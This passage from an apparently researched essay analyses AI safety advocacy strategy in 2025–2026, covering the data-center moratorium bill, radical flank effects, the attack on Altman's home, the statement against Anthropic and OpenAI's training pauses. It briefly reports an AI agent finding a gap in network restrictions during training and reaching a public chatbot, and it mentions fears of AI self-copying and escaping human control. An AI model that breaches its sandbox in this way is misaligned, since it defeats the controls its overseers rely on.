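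Trippenbach and colleagues agree with Leicht that a movement devoted only to AI safety is a bad idea, but they want a broader one. They think anger over teenagers who killed themselves after talking to chatbots could lead to independent audits and mandatory testing before release, which would also help against more dangerous systems. They admit it could instead end with age limits for chatbots. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026), Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that Congress will deal with AI one way or another and that whichever constituencies organize will shape the law, which would leave safety advocates who stay out of politics to avoid capture with no say.

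Leicht also worries about astroturfing, which means presenting an organized, funded campaign as spontaneous public feeling. His example is the proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, which 99 senators voted to strike down in 2025. In his account, Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn voiced popular opposition, and senators believed it was genuine. If safety groups had spent the previous months building a movement on the populist right, the moratorium's supporters could have traced phone calls opposing it back to donors and dismissed them. Politicians care about a few thousand activists mainly as evidence of what many other voters think, and activists are weaker evidence if someone paid to organize them.

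This is a plausible guess about something that did not happen. Leicht describes the opposition as a push led by Bannon, so senators evidently did not mind organized opposition when its leader had his own following. Opponents can also allege coordination even without a movement behind it, as Trump's allies did in September 2026 after a researcher resigned. But well-funded groups were publicizing AI risk at the time, which made the charge easier to believe. Groups that disclose their funding would at least avoid a scandal over hidden money.

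Leicht would rather have many narrow organizations, each speaking for a real constituency. He admires Encode, a youth group that made progress by working on laws against child sexual abuse material, and suggests similar work with artists or labor. Such groups would be harder to capture, and their mistakes would do less damage to safety researchers. They would have little reason to mention extinction, so this plan could leave the most drastic measures without organized supporters.

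### The data-center moratorium

In 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt construction of data centers, the large computing facilities that train and run AI. Sanders had met Yudkowsky and Soares in February and was speaking about extinction in the Senate. But by one count in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, more than 800 community groups in 49 states were organizing against data centers, mostly over water, electricity bills and noise rather than extinction.

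A week after the bill appeared, Leicht wrote in *Press Play To Continue* that a pause captured in this way would be worse than none. To win a majority, its supporters would need people worried about jobs, inequality or the environment, who all have larger lobbies than people worried about extinction. In the bargaining, safety advocates might get a construction ban but lose the limits on what companies develop internally. With elections approaching, politicians would take the domestic victory and leave an international treaty for later. Computing power, money and researchers would then move to other countries, where American voters have no influence. The bill did restrict chip exports, but Leicht expected supply chains to move eventually too.

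Climate activists can usually welcome a compromise because even a weak climate law cuts some emissions. Leicht argues that a pause in AI development is different because its benefit depends on a treaty, which is the hardest part to obtain. Belrose objects to a pause on similar grounds, but Leicht adds a political reason to expect a pause without one.

How much this matters depends on what one thinks of the current course of AI development. Leicht thinks it is unusually fortunate because hardware limits keep progress gradual, several private companies share the lead, and democracies control most of the supply chain. People who expect this course to end in extinction have much less to lose by disrupting it, but even they would gain little more than some extra time from a pause that only moved development abroad.

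No such law has passed, so the capture of a pause is still a forecast, but the reaction to the bill is easier to judge. The Republican senator Josh Hawley expressed sympathy with its sponsors' concerns, but the Democratic senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman attacked it within hours, using phrases such as "idiocy" and "China First". Leicht predicted that other moderates would also condemn the moratorium, because doing so would be an easy way to show that they were not against technology. That would hurt the campaign, though nobody has shown that Warner or Fetterman would otherwise have supported strict rules.

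### When radicals help moderates

Supporters of the bill can answer that it was never meant to pass and that it helps milder proposals through the radical flank effect, which Elmore expected radical demands to have. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that a radical flank can help everyone by making an issue more prominent, but can tarnish the whole movement, particularly if its members turn to violence. Leicht accepts research showing that radicals can help moderates if people see the two as clearly separate.

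Insulate Britain's roadblocks met these conditions fairly well, because more moderate groups wanted the same thing and could ask for it without blocking roads. Boiled Frogs' *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* describes a later experiment that compared 2,573 British adults who read a news article about a disruptive environmental protest with 649 who read none. The articles made the environment more salient, and most of their effects on opinion were positive. But British readers already knew what environmentalists wanted, whereas a protest may be the first thing some people hear about AI risk.

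*The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better* (2025) favored informing the public but argued that PauseAI was protesting too early. It argued that persuasion works best on the first attempt, so it would be damaging if people first associated the issue with "crazy fringe protestors". One commenter called the fear of backfire baseless and said that large protests can only grow out of small ones. Other commenters remembered large protests that had started without a long series of small ones. Neither side had data on how PauseAI's protests affected people who saw them.

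Leicht doubts that a radical flank can help in AI at all, because safety organizations and protesters often share donors, so the public may not tell them apart. He also argued that the data-center bill had no moderate counterpart, since moderates rejected its whole premise. The three frontier AI proposals before Congress in December 2026 weaken this second argument, because they pursue some of the same aims by milder means. The summer's security incidents probably did more to produce these proposals than the data-center bill did, but moderates were at least willing to take up the subject.

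### The attack on Altman's home

In the early hours of April 10, 2026, someone threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters. Transformer reported that he had written online about existential risk from AI and posted 34 messages over about two years in PauseAI's public chat group. These reports do not show that PauseAI encouraged the attack or knew of any plan. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment".

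The case shows how easily an organization can be linked to a crime, which supports Leicht's warning that experts will get the blame for a movement's worst moments. How much harm the link did is unclear. Some people on social media even cheered the attack, and nobody has measured whether it made the public or legislators less willing to listen to safety researchers.

Organizations act as if such associations are damaging. The Center for AI Safety parted with John Sherman, a former television producer, a little over two weeks after hiring him to lead its public engagement. Clips had surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut AI down once they learned that companies were risking their lives.

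That remark reflects Sherman's view that companies are changing society without asking anyone, and building systems that experts say could kill everybody. If he is right about the danger, the public has a right to know about it, even if telling them does not help to pass a law. This is a good reason not to hide the risk, but it does not settle how to describe it. Sherman's own experience shows that a careless phrase can become the focus of coverage.

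He now wants the movement to seek out parents, workers and people living near data centers. Transformer argues that such a coalition would also make violence less likely by giving angry people something useful to do. Climate activists warned of disaster for decades without setting off a comparable wave of attacks on oil executives. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how a coalition would affect the few people already considering violence. A larger coalition would also have more speakers whom no single group could control.

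## How public pressure affects researchers, AI companies and the race

Many of the leading experts on AI safety work for the companies that campaigners criticize. Even if voters welcomed the campaigners' message, public pressure could backfire by driving these experts away or distorting their employers' priorities.

### Driving researchers away

In 2023 Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, described two possible futures for the AI safety community. In the first, the best young machine-learning researchers come to the community to discuss the newest models. They absorb the main ideas about alignment and gain the practical experience that good safety research requires. When the public eventually demands regulation, governments can hire from a large pool of competent people who are reasonable about the risks.

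In the second future, AI safety resembles environmentalism. It reaches more people but repels many of the experts it needs. Campaigners exaggerate the dangers of current models to win support. They also block useful alignment research because it might speed up AI or help people misuse it, much as environmentalists have blocked nuclear power. The resulting laws have many loopholes because campaigners care more about making a statement than about the details. Ngo admitted to caricaturing both futures, but he had seen signs of the second. For example, someone had told a friend of his that machine-learning researchers were "worse than Hitler". He thought public advocacy for strong regulation could be valuable, but campaigning for a pause risked bringing about the second future.

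A former organizer of Fridays for Future climate protests said this description did not match their experience. Climate activists and scientists had been publicly united, the organizer said, and the movement always told people to "listen to the science", but the organizer conceded that opposing nuclear power had been foolish. Ngo answered that a closer comparison was an oil executive who wanted to learn how to cut his company's emissions, and who would probably not be welcomed.

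Their disagreement depends on the experts' role in the industry. Climate scientists don't produce oil, so activists can attack the oil industry and keep the scientists as allies. In AI, the same people often build the models and study their dangers, so attacking the companies is more likely to offend potential allies.

Many experts rejected warnings about AI risk early on. *A.I. experts downplay ‘nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords’* (Taylor, 2023) reported that more than 1,300 had signed a letter calling AI a force for good and not a threat to humanity. They may have held this view before anyone campaigned, so the letter is not evidence that campaigns alienated them. Few employees of the leading companies supported the 2025 call to ban superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) lists as signatories six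 current staff at Anthropic, four at OpenAI and five at Google DeepMind. None were from the companies' leadership, though the chief executive of z.AI, a Chinese developer, signed.

Far more employees backed a milder request in July 2026. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 people at AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They warned that AI might soon take over AI research and speed it up beyond human control, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed. When there were 1,134 signers, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta, and 267 had withheld their names.

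The second group of signers numbered more than a thousand, compared with 15 in the first, but it asked only for the ability to slow down later, so the increase does not show that people changed their minds. Anthropic had called for the same option in June, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, so its staff risked little by signing. Events also contributed to the increase. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who signed, described the statement as a plea that followed "warning shots", and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) credited the momentum to unsettling leaps in AI capability over the summer.

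Still, three years of protests, petitions and blunt warnings had not made these researchers unwilling to support restraint in public. Ngo also worried about whether talented people would join the safety community at all. Testing that would require asking young machine-learning researchers why they did or did not go into safety work. It may also be too early to tell, since one reader of Ngo's comment guessed that environmentalism had taken at least five years to go wrong in this way.

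### The statement against Anthropic

In November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, campaigners published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accused Anthropic, the company with the closest ties to the AI safety community, of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. It also said the company used "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public, and was "not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety led the effort, and more than 1,000 people signed within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*.

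The signers included Soares, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, quotes Hendrycks as saying that members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything". Verdon's signature shows that safety campaigners can sometimes win over their usual opponents, but an accelerationist can distrust Anthropic and still oppose any slowdown, so signing does not imply support for a pause.

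The dispute was bitter enough to alienate people. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company most likely "to get everyone killed" (Nolan 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). A spokesperson replied that Anthropic was trying to start a "race to the top on safety" by showing that a careful company could succeed commercially. But concern about AI drew one researcher, Coxon, into the campaign. He had worked at Anthropic until September and was one of the more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters that week. In his resignation posts, he had written that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" (Fortune 2026).

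How much Anthropic's goodwill matters to campaigners depends on their strategy. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, describe a debate over whether to persuade developers to stop or to keep the most responsible ones in the lead. If keeping responsible developers in the lead is the right approach, a successful attack on Anthropic could help less careful rivals, even if all the accusations are true. If persuading developers to stop is right, the goodwill of a company that keeps racing matters much less. Anthropic still raised more than $81 billion the day after the statement, in the largest initial public offering ever.

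### Looking safe instead of being safe

A participant in the EA Forum's September 2023 debate thought that most attempts to mobilize the public would fail, but that successful ones could do harm inside AI companies. The participant argued that a company under public pressure has to satisfy people who can't judge technical work. The best alignment research is detailed and hard to explain, so it earns the company little credit, and managers have a reason to shift effort to whatever looks good. In the extreme case, compliance and public relations departments replace the safety teams.

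This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being reliable once people make it their target. The participant expected lawmakers to respond in the same way, as governments did when they banned plastic straws. For example, the public might turn against reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training models on people's ratings of their answers. If lawmakers then made this method burdensome, companies might switch to letting AI improve itself, which the participant considered much more dangerous.

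The participant said public pressure creates more will to act, which they called a "huge advantage". They still opposed campaigning for a pause, mainly because the best alignment work seemed to happen inside AI companies.

The participant instead proposed a law under which test results would trigger a pause. For example, a developer might have to stop once its model could do 80 percent of the tasks involved in copying itself without human help, with 80 percent reliability. Work could resume once the developer showed that the danger would not arise. Researchers could study more powerful models in the meantime, which partly answers Belrose's objection to a pause. More people might also accept a rule against building AI that had proved dangerous. But such a rule is harder to explain, and the participant guessed that a public campaign can use only about five words.

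Anthropic had a voluntary version of this idea, its responsible scaling policy. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group, described it as a pledge to stop building if the company's tools outgrew its ability to control them. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause even if other companies didn't. This supports the participant's preference for a law, since a company can withdraw a promise when competition makes it hard to keep. But a law needs legislators' votes, and campaigners say public pressure is how to get them.

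Companies also have reasons to look safe when nobody is protesting. Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, said that Anthropic had used a "veneer of safety" to market itself. If she is right, customers and investors already reward companies for looking safe, and outside critics may be the ones who expose the difference between how safe a company looks and how safe it is. A LessWrong writer similarly argued that oil companies' green advertising was often superficial, but that the realistic alternative was no promise at all, and activists could use the promises against the companies.

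### OpenAI's pauses

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026). OpenAI paused work again in September after an accident in which an AI agent practicing searches on a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

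OpenAI's safety case, its argument that the training was safe, had assumed that the model could not access the live internet. The company stopped the run, then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tried to break the system again. The pause ended on October 1. Later that month, OpenAI announced that frontier models would have no internet access at all during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*).

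The September pause resembled the one proposed in 2023, because evidence of danger triggered it and work could resume only after further tests. But the evidence came from an accident, and OpenAI itself decided when to stop and restart.

It is unclear whether public pressure played any part in the pauses. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that attention to AI risk surged after Coxon resigned, less than two weeks before the September accident. The August pause came before that surge but after the summer's security incidents and the employees' statement. OpenAI gave a technical reason for the September pause, but it could also have been worried about its image.

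Even if pressure did contribute, closing a security gap is real safety work that also looks good to the public. The 2023 argument is about cases where the work that looks good differs from the work that improves safety. A better test would compare the staff and computing power companies give to obscure alignment research before and after a surge of public attention.

### Wanting the technology sooner

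People who hear that AI is dangerous may also conclude that it is powerful. An EA Forum writer who wanted a pause feared that campaigning for one would backfire for this reason. When Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom first warned about advanced AI, many readers concluded that nobody should build it, but a few decided that they should build it themselves. The writer thought the warnings were still worthwhile because they created the field of alignment research. The writer worried more about governments, because they have more power to do harm. An official who believes that AI could overpower humanity may also believe that it could overpower a rival country, and fund a faster program. The writer thought campaigning for a pause was about equally likely to do good or harm on balance.

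American officials did worry about a race in 2026, but events other than public campaigns explain much of the concern. Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* describes how a Chinese model prompted fears of a new panic in Washington in July. New models from Anthropic and OpenAI had already made AI safety more prominent there by May, when American and Chinese leaders discussed it in Beijing, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73*. By July, according to a report Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #176 Part 2*, the White House was using emergency powers to stall the most advanced models, which is the opposite of what the EA Forum writer feared.

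Trump's later claim that the danger was a hoax doesn't fit the writer's account either, which requires an official who believes the warning. The Politico poll on China fits better, because many respondents feared AI but did not want to fall behind other countries. However, the poll did not test whether warnings had made them more eager to win. Better evidence would be officials citing the warnings as a reason to speed up, or spending that rose after warnings and not just after new models.

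The evidence about investors is also ambiguous. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and people still bought the shares. But companies routinely disclose risks to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning may not have attracted anyone. CBS News' *Anthropic files for IPO, touting AI's ability to "improve how humans live"* (2026) reported that Anthropic also promoted AI's ability to improve people's lives. The Center for AI Safety accuses the company of presenting self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage. If so, investors may want the capability that Anthropic warns about, whether or not anyone campaigns against it.

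### Hearing a sales pitch

Skeptics may disbelieve the same warning. Michael Serazio, a communication professor, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that talk of extinction helps sell AI, whether or not the speaker intends it to. He reasons that if AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails. He accepts that the risks may be real, and quotes Coxon's insistence that his own warning was "not a marketing stunt".

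Sacks instead accuses Amodei of using fear to obtain rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, Fortune (2026) reported in August. The same article describes an investor who blamed Amodei for the public's negative view of AI, which had fed opposition to data centers. The warnings therefore seem to put off some customers, even if they are meant as marketing.

Researchers could measure this skepticism by showing people the same warning from an AI executive, an academic and a protester, then asking whether they believed it and whether they supported regulation. People should be most likely to suspect a sales pitch from the executive, who has something to sell. Researchers would need separate evidence, such as government budgets, to tell whether officials were speeding up AI development. Remedies for the two problems may also conflict, because a demonstration of what AI can do might convince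 a skeptic but make an ambitious official more eager to have it.

### What companies and governments already know

One reply to the fear of a faster race is that the race has already started. A reader told the EA Forum writer that the leading companies already had enough money and talent to end the world. The reader added that governments that joined the race might slow it by dividing up the researchers and hardware, and might also negotiate a treaty. The writer answered that campaigners could still increase attention to AI because it had not reached its maximum.

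By 2026, the reply that campaigners add little to what officials know about AI's power had become more convincing for the United States and China, whose leaders were discussing AI directly. It is weaker for governments and investors that have paid less attention. It also raises the question of why campaigners could still teach officials about AI's dangers. One answer is that anyone can see what AI does by using it, while the argument that AI could cause human extinction depends on claims about future systems. Many of the British lawmakers whom ControlAI briefed probably knew that AI was powerful before they heard why it might cause extinction.
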